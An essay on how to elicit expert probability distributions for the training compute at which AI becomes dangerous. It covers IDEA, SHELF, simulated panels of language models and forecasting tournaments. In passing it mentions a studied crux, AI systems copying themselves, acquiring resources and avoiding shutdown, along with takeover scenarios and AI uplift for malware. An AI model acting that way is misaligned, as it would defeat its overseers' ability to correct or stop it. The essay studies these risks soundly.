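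The closest thing to an IDEA study of how much training compute makes AI dangerous relates harm to a model's capabilities instead of its compute. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a gang that has tricked its way into a large American company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had given the gang a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI, and the experts estimated how much a language model would raise that chance.

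The organisers described the model's abilities using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They chose five problems, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts to estimate the gang's chance of success if that problem were the hardest the model could solve. Experts had 15 minutes per problem: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

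The organisers invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend. Two more left halfway through, and the organisers excluded another two who had misunderstood the question. This left estimates from seven people for the first two problems and five for the rest. The participants had worked in two separate groups, with colleagues from the same organisation split between them.

| Hardest problem the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A's average | Group B's average | Everyone's average |
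|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of early 2025 raised the gang's chances to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise them to between 40% and 65%. The average of 58% for the hardest problem is a little misleading, because three people said 70% or 75% and two said 38%. Group A thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that had it would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than competition problems, so a model's success on the problems is little evidence that it would help with an attack. An experiment in which people attempted realistic attacks with and without a model might settle this disagreement,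 but more competition problems wouldn't.

The workshop also had problems that more time would have fixed. Some experts assumed that the model could solve the problem every time, while others assumed that it could solve it once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate at each step because the problems came in order of difficulty.

Nine months later, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turned the workshop into a full method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They split an attack into the number of attackers, how often each tries, the chance of success at each stage and the damage done. Experts use the four-step question to estimate these at about five levels of capability. They now define the hardest problem a model "can solve" as one it solves more than nine times in ten, while mostly failing at anything harder. A computer then draws random values from the experts' ranges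 thousands of times to get a distribution for the total damage.

Because the process is so thorough, one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates rare, enormous losses, that it treats some related quantities as independent, and that there is little real-world data to check it against.

### From capability to compute

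Experts could use the same design to estimate how much training compute makes AI dangerous, in two stages. Security experts would judge the harm at each level of capability, as in the workshop, and a separate group would estimate how much training compute it takes to reach each level with the methods of a specified year.

The first stage needs a definition of danger. Suppose a government calls a model dangerous if it would let the gang succeed more often than not. By Group A's averages, danger begins with a model that can solve the four-hour problem. By everyone's averages, it begins at five and a half hours, and by Group B's it doesn't begin anywhere in the range. So the experts' uncertainty about harm becomes a probability, p_k, that level k is the lowest dangerous level. In the second stage, the other group gives the probability, F_k(C), that C FLOP or less is enough to reach level k.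 If D is danger-onset compute, then

P(D ≤ C) = p_1F_1(C) + p_2F_2(C) + … + p_nF_n(C).

Suppose the security experts give a 40% chance that danger begins at the fourth level, a 20% chance that it begins at the fifth and a 40% chance that it begins at neither. The second group gives a 50% chance that 10^26 FLOP is enough to reach the fourth level and a 10% chance that it is enough to reach the fifth. The chance that danger begins at or below 10^26 FLOP is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 22%.

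The main advantage is that nobody has to be an expert in everything. Security specialists don't have to estimate FLOP, and engineers at AI companies don't have to judge what is dangerous. Company staff would still have a stake in the outcome of the second stage, but their answers are easier to check because models with known compute and scores already exist.

However, the formula assumes that the two stages are independent. If a new training method reduced the compute needed for every level and also gave models dangerous abilities that the problems don't measure, the formula would understate the risk. The link from compute to capability is also imprecise, because existing models give only an upper bound on the compute needed to reach a given score.

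Splitting the question can also make the answers inconsistent. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who estimate small pieces of it may each picture a different chain of events, so the combined estimate describes nothing that could happen.

The design's worst flaw is that its test problems are not hard enough to cover every danger. A hacking problem that took people five and a half hours is useful for thinking about criminals, but solving it is far short of replacing an AI company's entire research staff. For that danger, the organisers would need test problems harder than any existing model can solve, and experts would have to imagine a model that could solve them. The two-stage design is therefore best suited to misuse by people, where the harm is familiar and experts can start from its rate without AI. For loss of control, asking directly about compute may be no worse.

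### Panels made of language models

Since experts are slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing them with language models. Five copies of a model each play a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each copy gives estimates and reasons, another copy summarises them without saying which expert gave which, and the five then revise their estimates.

The quantities of interest have no known values, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on benchmark scores, which do. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. On three benchmarks, panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems' scores. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the systems and the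 benchmark, the correlation between estimates and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the earlier estimates had relied on prior knowledge of the systems and not just patterns in the scores.

They also reran three studies that had used human experts. On the malware workshop, GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of Group A on average, while Groups A and B were 16.6 points apart. The match with Group A is less impressive than it sounds, because when humans disagree this much, a language model is very likely to agree with some of them. Murray and colleagues had built their own panel from a different model, and it gave much more doubtful answers about whether a model that solves Cybench would be much use to criminals, on the same grounds as Group B.

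The panels were worse at expressing uncertainty. Their stated ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model different roles also did not produce independent panellists. After the panellists saw the summary, estimates from the same model in different roles differed by only 0.5 points on average, while estimates from different models in the same role still differed by 4.4 points.

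I would not let a panel of AI models replace people in estimating danger-onset compute, and governments might reasonably object to asking an AI company's product how strictly to regulate the company. Such a panel could still help with preparation. In the rerun of a study on ransomware, the models gave oddly low figures for the ransom, and their reasoning showed that they had interpreted the question as an average over all attacks, including those where the victim doesn't pay. Clearer wording mostly fixed this. Finding such an ambiguity before the experts arrive would save them a lot of time.

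### Learning or conformity

Experts' answers usually get closer together between rounds. Supporters of Delphi and IDEA attribute this to learning, but experts may just dislike disagreeing with the group. In that case, the second round makes the panel look more certain without making it better informed.

There is some evidence for the objection. In the human ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz reran, the spread of the experts' answers fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55 on their measure. The experts moved towards the panel's average, but they rarely mentioned it when explaining their answers. The malware workshop may support the objection too, since each group settled on its own argument and the two groups ended up far apart. However, the groups already differed on the second problem before discussing it, so the cause may be who was in which group.

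Some changes of mind look like learning. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shown that it matters whether a problem resembles a real network, not just whether it is hard. Another dropped from 75% to 30% on the easiest problem, and may have misread the question at first. Experts also don't accept every number they see. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. However, this test involved only one reviewer, who was working alone rather than in a group.

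The experts' answers in the Australian study moved closer to the truth, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The pooled answers were already very accurate, so experts who moved towards them purely to conform would also have improved. Improvement in the pooled answers is a better test, because conformity alone would add no information to them. The pooled best estimates improved very slightly, so I think discussion teaches experts something, but less than their individual improvement suggests.

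An expert can be right to move towards the group, since disagreement from eight equally well-informed people is evidence that the expert is wrong. But moving towards the group harms the panel's estimate of its own uncertainty, and a compute limit depends on that estimate. If an expert raises their 5% point from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to fit in, a cautious government loses the warning it most needs.

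The organisers can at least make conformity visible. They should publish the answers from before and after the discussion, and ask everyone who changes a number which fact or argument led to the change. They could also send half the panel only the others' reasons and the other half both reasons and numbers. If the second half's answers converge much more, the experts are conforming to the numbers they see, and the first-round answers better reflect how uncertain they are.

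## SHELF: one distribution from a discussion

In a SHELF workshop, the experts meet, argue, and agree on one probability distribution. Delphi organisers keep their experts apart, and IDEA facilitators let them talk but collect their final answers separately. Of the three methods, SHELF gives experts the best chance to learn from each other but also puts them under the most pressure to conform.

SHELF is a free package of documents, templates and software that the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. EFSA calls it the Sheffield protocol and used it for its *Dietary reference values for sodium*. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a one-day workshop that O'Hagan ran for the UK Department of Health in 2014, where five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

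### Before the meeting

O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts, since more people usually lengthen the discussion without adding to it. He advises against inviting anyone, however distinguished, who would naturally defer to another member or whose opinions are too firm to take account of other people's. They can send in their judgements in writing instead. On the dangers of AI, this rule would exclude many of the best-known people on both sides. The panel would be easier to run without them, but their absence would be part of the reason it agreed.

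The organisers then prepare an evidence dossier, a single document with all the most relevant evidence. People give too much weight to evidence that comes to mind easily, which tends to be recent or their own, and the dossier is meant to remind them of the rest. The client drafts it, and the experts add anything missing before the workshop. The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* recommends short bullet points, with the detail in appendices.

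A dossier on danger-onset compute would need:

- the full question, with the tests that define the dangerous capability
- the training compute and test scores of existing models, marking which figures came from developers and which are outsiders' estimates
- estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, with the whole range that Ho and colleagues found
- evidence on how much reinforcement learning and other refinements add to a model's abilities
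- what developers and outside evaluators have found about how close current models are to the capability
- the best written case that slightly larger models will be dangerous, and the best written case that present methods will never get there
- a list of what outsiders don't know, with whatever ranges company staff have supplied in confidence

The dossier can bias the panel. Its figures for existing models may pull answers towards the size of today's training runs, and a government that has already decided for or against a ban could choose evidence that favours its position. Letting the experts add to the draft helps, as long as some of them disagree with the government.

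Finally, the experts need training, because few of them have ever had to state a quartile. In O'Hagan's workshop, training, a practice question and a review of the dossier took up the whole morning, and work on the illness rate for the over-85s began at 14:15. Written instructions may not be enough. When EFSA first tried a Delphi study with probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

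### Private judgements

Each expert starts by privately writing down a lower and an upper plausible limit, which should be far enough apart that the expert would be very surprised if the truth fell outside them. The facilitator tests the limits by asking the expert to imagine a report of a value just outside them. Suppose an expert's lower limit is 10^24 FLOP, and somebody reports having built the dangerous model with 9 × 10^23. The limit can stay if the expert's first thought is that the report must be mistaken, but it is too high if the report seems believable. The facilitator then announces the lowest and highest limits on the panel, without saying whose they are, and lets everyone reconsider.

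Experts give the limits first because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. Considering both extremes gives the expert an anchor on each side of the median, and O'Hagan expects the effects of the two anchors to roughly cancel out. The numbers also come from the expert rather than the facilitator.

O'Hagan doesn't treat the limits as an exact range, such as a 95% range, because he doubts people can tell such ranges apart. He asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport. Some gave a journey time that they were 95% confident of beating, and others gave one that they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The class was small, but *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, also says that people struggle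 with the extremes of a distribution because they have few unlikely events to compare them with.

The experts therefore describe their uncertainty nearer the middle, in one of three ways. The quartile method starts with the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then splits each half into two equally likely parts. If the median is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the facilitator might ask for a lower value such that the expert would be equally willing to bet £10 that the truth is below it or that the truth is between it and the median. If the expert answers 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is the lower quartile.

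Dstl suggests asking for the "most likely" value instead of the median, to avoid confusing people. This is bad advice for training compute. If an expert thinks danger will probably begin around 10^26 FLOP but might not begin until 10^32, their median is well above their most likely value.

In the tertile method, the expert instead chooses two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. In the roulette method, the expert spreads counters over about ten bins that cover the plausible range. Putting three counters in one bin and one in another means the expert thinks the first is three times as likely to contain the true value. Experts find this easy, but O'Hagan prefers the other two methods, partly because people are tempted to arrange the counters into a nice shape.

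People also tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. When O'Hagan asked a class how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, those who saw "less than 60" as one category gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw it split in two gave the two parts a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, but an organiser who divided everything below 10^25 FLOP into several bins could similarly make danger at low levels of compute look more likely.

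A compute limit depends heavily on the low tail of the distribution, which the experts haven't yet described. The facilitator estimates the tail by fitting a curve to each expert's quartiles or tertiles, then shows the expert the curve's 5% point and asks why the true value is unlikely to be that low. An expert who can't give a good reason should change those values or choose another curve.

### The rational impartial observer

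Once everyone is satisfied with their answers, the facilitator shows all the curves to the group and asks the experts to explain their differences, referring to the dossier where they can. The facilitator has to bring in quiet members, interrupt those who talk too much, and stop the discussion when it becomes repetitive. An argument shouldn't count twice because two people make it. The written record lists the participants and their conflicts of interest but doesn't say who made which remarks.

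The experts will still disagree at the end, but SHELF requires them to agree on what a rational impartial observer, nicknamed RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing the discussion. EFSA's *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, for which seven experts met in person, describes RIO's view as "not an average or compromise" between the experts' answers. RIO gives more weight to the arguments that held up better in the discussion.

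This way of asking is clever because an expert who would never say "I was wrong about 10^28 FLOP" may admit that the estimate wouldn't convince a neutral listener. O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts asked for RIO's view have always agreed on a distribution. The choice of panel must have helped, since he advises leaving out the experts least likely to agree.

To get RIO's distribution, the facilitator usually picks three values and asks the group for the probability that the truth is above or below each. Asking for RIO's median instead would encourage the experts to negotiate a number halfway between their own. The facilitator then fits a curve to the three probabilities and asks the group whether RIO would accept what the curve implies.

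The facilitator should also compare this curve with the private ones. If the group is more certain than its earlier disagreement warrants, and nothing in the discussion explains why, seeking agreement may have made the experts overconfident. This check is hard to document. In O'Hagan's own workshop, the group gave a 20% chance that the illness rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately given less than 25%. O'Hagan says he questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it. But the record doesn't include those reasons, and he accepts that readers will wonder whether the figure is defensible.

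### Two experts, three answers

Suppose experts A and B estimate danger-onset compute in powers of ten. A's lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 25.5, 26.5 and 27.5, or about 3 × 10^25, 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. B's are 27, 28.5 and 30. Both assume that some amount of compute would be enough to make AI dangerous.

The quartiles of a normal curve are 0.6745 standard deviations from its median. A's quartiles are 1 away from the median, so A's standard deviation is 1/0.6745, or 1.48. B's quartiles are 1.5 away, so B's standard deviation is 2.22. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is about a third of a standard deviation below A's median, so A's curve gives a 37% chance that danger begins below the limit. The limit is 1.1 standard deviations below B's median, so B's curve gives a 13% chance.

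There are two obvious ways to average these experts' distributions. The linear pool averages their probabilities at each amount of compute, so the chance that danger begins below 10^26 is (37% + 13%)/2, or 25%. The other way averages their quantiles. The medians average to 27.5 and the standard deviations to 1.85, and the resulting normal curve puts the same chance at 21%.

| | Mean (power of ten) | Standard deviation | Chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP | Limit with a 10% chance that danger begins below it |
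|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 26.5 | 1.48 | 37% | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Expert B | 28.5 | 2.22 | 13% | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Linear pool | 27.5 | 2.14 | 25% | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Averaged quantiles | 27.5 | 1.85 | 21% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The two averages treat disagreement between the experts differently. The linear pool describes somebody who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. That person shares each expert's uncertainty and is also unsure which expert to believe, so the pool's variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of the two experts' variances plus the square of half the distance between their means: (1.48² + 2.22²)/2 + 1² = 4.6. Averaging quantiles instead describes an imaginary expert halfway between A and B, who is about as uncertain as they are. The disagreement moves the centre of the curve but doesn't widen it. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*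 (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) shows that the two averages always have the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower distribution. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found that averaged quantiles were poorly calibrated in 28 of 49 studies.

For A and B the two methods differ modestly, although a government willing to accept a 10% risk would end up on one side or the other of the EU's 10^25 threshold depending on which it used. The difference is much larger when the experts are confident and far apart. Suppose one expert's curve is centred on 10^25 FLOP and another's on 10^29, each with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The linear pool gives a 49% chance that danger begins below 10^26. Averaging the quantiles gives 2% and puts nearly all the probability around 10^27, where neither expert thinks danger begins. A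 government that wants to be cautious should use the linear pool.

The choice of curve also affects the low tail. In *Getting Started with SHELF*, Oakley (2021) fits ten curves to the same three judgements in an example about a candidate's share of the vote, and the curves' 5th percentiles range from about 2% to 17%.

In a SHELF workshop, A and B would discuss their views and agree on one distribution instead of having a formula combine them. The facilitator might choose 10^26, 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP and ask how likely RIO would think it is that danger begins below each. If A and B agreed on a curve with a mean of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that danger begins below 10^26 would fall to 7%. That could be right if they had found decisive evidence during the discussion, but if they had agreed because they were tired of arguing, the government would be better off using the linear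 pool's 25%.

### Does discussion beat averaging?

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) tested this with three consultants involved in a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The consultants first answered ten seed questions alone. Later, still without knowing the answers, they discussed the same questions in a SHELF meeting and agreed on a distribution for each. The researchers compared the agreed distributions with the equal-weight linear pool of the earlier answers.

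SHELF scored better than the linear pool on all three measures. The average squared error of its medians was 18.8, against 26.6 for the pool. On the two measures of the whole distribution, it scored 34.9 against 37.3, where lower is better, and 0.64 against 0.51, where higher is better. Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, did better than SHELF on the first measure and worse on the other two. SHELF's distributions were usually the narrowest but still scored well, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

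The comparison favors SHELF, though, because only the SHELF meeting had a facilitator to explain the questions, which the consultants said helped. One consultant had given very different answers from the others on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and their views converged once they talked. Much of SHELF's advantage may therefore come from clearing up misunderstandings, which an IDEA discussion would also do. The consultants gave only a group answer after the discussion, so the study can't show whether agreeing on one distribution was better than having each consultant revise their own privately and averaging the results.

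Discussion can move a group beyond the range of its members' original answers, which averaging can't do. This happened on two questions about the trial itself, where the consultants looked at published data on the existing test and agreed on distributions that gave more weight to low values than any of them had privately. For danger-onset compute, a test result might similarly make all the experts realise they have been too relaxed.

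O'Hagan thinks nobody can say which of the leading methods, including SHELF, is most accurate, because a proper test would have to randomly assign many real experts to different methods and ask them many questions whose answers later become known. He does argue that a linear pool represents nobody's beliefs, whereas SHELF's distribution represents RIO's. This difference matters less than it may seem, because RIO is fictional. A government needs a well-calibrated estimate, and it can use one without knowing whose belief it is.

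### Who steers the result

One senior or forceful expert, or two who think alike, can dominate a meeting. O'Hagan replies that a good facilitator can prevent this, and that avoiding the risk altogether would mean giving up the discussion. As further safeguards, everyone in SHELF commits to private judgements before anyone speaks, and the record shows how far the group moved from them. But RIO offers less protection than it appears to, because the experts decide which arguments would persuade RIO, and an expert who is sure that danger is far off will probably also be sure that any rational person would agree.

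The facilitator has even more influence, because they choose the three values, decide when to stop and challenge the group on RIO's behalf. An EFSA study, *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, gives an example. Three experts had each proposed a different distribution, and a fourth preferred one from the previous round that another expert considered unreasonable. The facilitator then added one more to reflect the range of the other four, and in both tails it lay between them. This looks a lot like the compromise that EFSA tells experts not to make, though it may have been a sensible solution.

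According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documents carefully, but in the article O'Hagan insists on an expert. A question as contentious as a compute limit surely needs an expert facilitator, and the organisers should also run at least two panels with different facilitators. The two groups in Murray and colleagues' malware workshop reached very different answers. If only one had met, its members' agreement would have been misleadingly reassuring.

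### When there are two camps

Experts find it hardest to agree when they have seen different things. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, a 2025 review of methods for clinical trials, finds that the worry about reaching agreement is especially common for rare diseases, where each doctor has seen only a few patients and their symptoms may differ. AI experts are in a similar position, since only a company's own staff know its unpublished models.

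If the experts do agree on a single curve, it can obscure that they began as two camps. The standard curves that facilitators fit usually have one peak. When Williams and colleagues averaged the consultants' distributions, some of the results had two peaks, implying that the new test was likely to detect about 80% or nearly 100% of cases but unlikely to detect 90%. They found this implausible and preferred SHELF's single peak. They may be right about a test's accuracy, but if half of a panel thinks present methods are nearly enough for dangerous AI and the other half thinks it needs a breakthrough, two peaks may represent the panel's views better.

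SHELF now includes a tool for this, called the extension method. The experts first identify the issue that divides them and agree on how likely each side is to be right. They then agree on a separate distribution for each possibility. Suppose A and B differ because A thinks that training models on problems a computer can mark will also make them good at research a computer can't mark, and B doesn't. They might agree that RIO would give A's view a 60% chance of being right, and that A's curve would be reasonable if it were right and B's if it weren't. The chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP is then 0.6 × 37% + 0.4 × 13%, or about 27%.

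The arithmetic is the same as for a linear pool that gives A 60% of the weight, but here 60% is the probability that a testable claim is true. If researchers found the claim to be false, the panel could lower its estimate to 13% without meeting again.

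## Forecasting tournaments and the gap between experts and superforecasters

Participants in a forecasting tournament answer a long list of questions, giving a probability or a few quantiles for each and often adding written reasons. They may work in teams and revise their forecasts after reading what others have written, but they don't have to agree. When the organisers learn an outcome, they score every forecast of it, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes. A tournament gets quicker answers to far more questions than a SHELF workshop, which can spend a day on one quantity, and its scores show who tends to be right.

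Prizes only help if the scoring rewards honesty. One common rule, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The penalty they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster loses points on average by exaggerating to look bold or hedging to look careful.

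The scoring rule is much less useful for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 3% chance, another gives it 0.4%, and it doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.0009 and 0.000016. Luck on a single ordinary question would outweigh that difference. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to reward, because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for a correct prediction. When organisers can't check the answer to a question, they can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another capable group's median answer.

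### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, METR's partner in the pilot study on AI progress, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. It recruited 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The superforecasters' track records covered predictions up to about two years ahead, but many XPT questions ran to 2100.

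The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
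| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about near-term risk. For 2100, the experts' median forecast was about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. For 2030, the ratios were 35 and 200, respectively.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups also differed most on AI, measured in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. Counting all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Forecasters' estimates for AI may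 therefore partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is, and a panel on training compute would have the same problem. Its organisers could check for this by including a few questions about unrelated dangers.

Hardly anyone changed their mind, although the institute had offered money for persuading others. Some participants who commented on the announcement gave practical reasons for this, so it doesn't necessarily mean that argument is useless on this subject. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, with hastily written notes and feedback that could take over a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate.

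The experts weren't typical of their fields either. About 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the ones who took the subject most seriously. The median of 3% for extinction is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

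These small probabilities are also less reliable than they look. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be as large as the gap between the two groups.

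### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers thought the XPT had failed to change minds because its participants had too many other questions to consider. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, one question and much more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking by video for the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

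Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but much of that fall had nothing to do with the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

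The 20% isn't an estimate of what AI experts think, because the researchers chose people who disagreed. They found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. The study is more useful for finding out why people disagree. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

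Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics didn't find theoretical arguments very persuasive, but a demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be a little less worried if several more years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

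Even a good question can leave a sceptic's estimate low. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. The sceptic's estimate will rise to 3.37% if the event happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't, so the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 1%. By the study's measure this is a good crux, at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Yet even after more than tripling, the sceptic's estimate would still be far below 20%.

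The groups also differed in which questions would most change their minds. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Evidence about near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress would not have changed either group's views much.

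The two groups partly agreed about the long run. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They were also fairly close on whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

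The two groups disagreed sharply about what happens in between. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to go far beyond human abilities in every field. They also thought that AI was less likely to develop murderous goals, that killing everyone would be harder, and that society would respond more competently. These disagreements reflected different outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

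How much these two groups disagreed on a panel about danger-onset compute would therefore depend on how danger was defined. They might give similar answers if danger meant AI that can do nearly all mental work. But if it meant AI that can take control from humanity, the sceptics might give answers many powers of ten higher than the other group's, or say that no amount of compute would be enough.

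The gap may also matter less for policy than one would expect from its size. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Which group predicted AI progress better

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public.

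Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
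| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because language models improving faster than expected helped produce all of them. Multiplying each group's probabilities together would assume independence, and would make the combined outcome about 65 times likelier on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'. The ratio on any one question, which is between two and four, is a fairer guide to how much this evidence favours the experts.

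The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was also nearly twice the superforecasters', and the actual amount was a small fraction of either. The experts may therefore have been less wrong about AI because they expect more from technology in general, and high expectations happened to be right for AI.

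Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend line. This suggests that a panel on training compute should start with the trend for anything that has one, such as the growth of training runs, and save its judgement for questions without one.

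The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, so the institute could not use accuracy to decide whose views on extinction to trust, as it had hoped to. Perhaps predicting a test score in 2024 and judging the risk of extinction by 2100 are different skills. It's also possible that 38 questions are too few to separate skill from luck. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, which will help with the small sample but not with the possible difference in skills.

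### Where the two groups stand in 2026

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public roughly every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that the panel includes 339 experts and that about half of the variation in their forecasts comes from disagreement between them, with the rest coming from each expert's own uncertainty.

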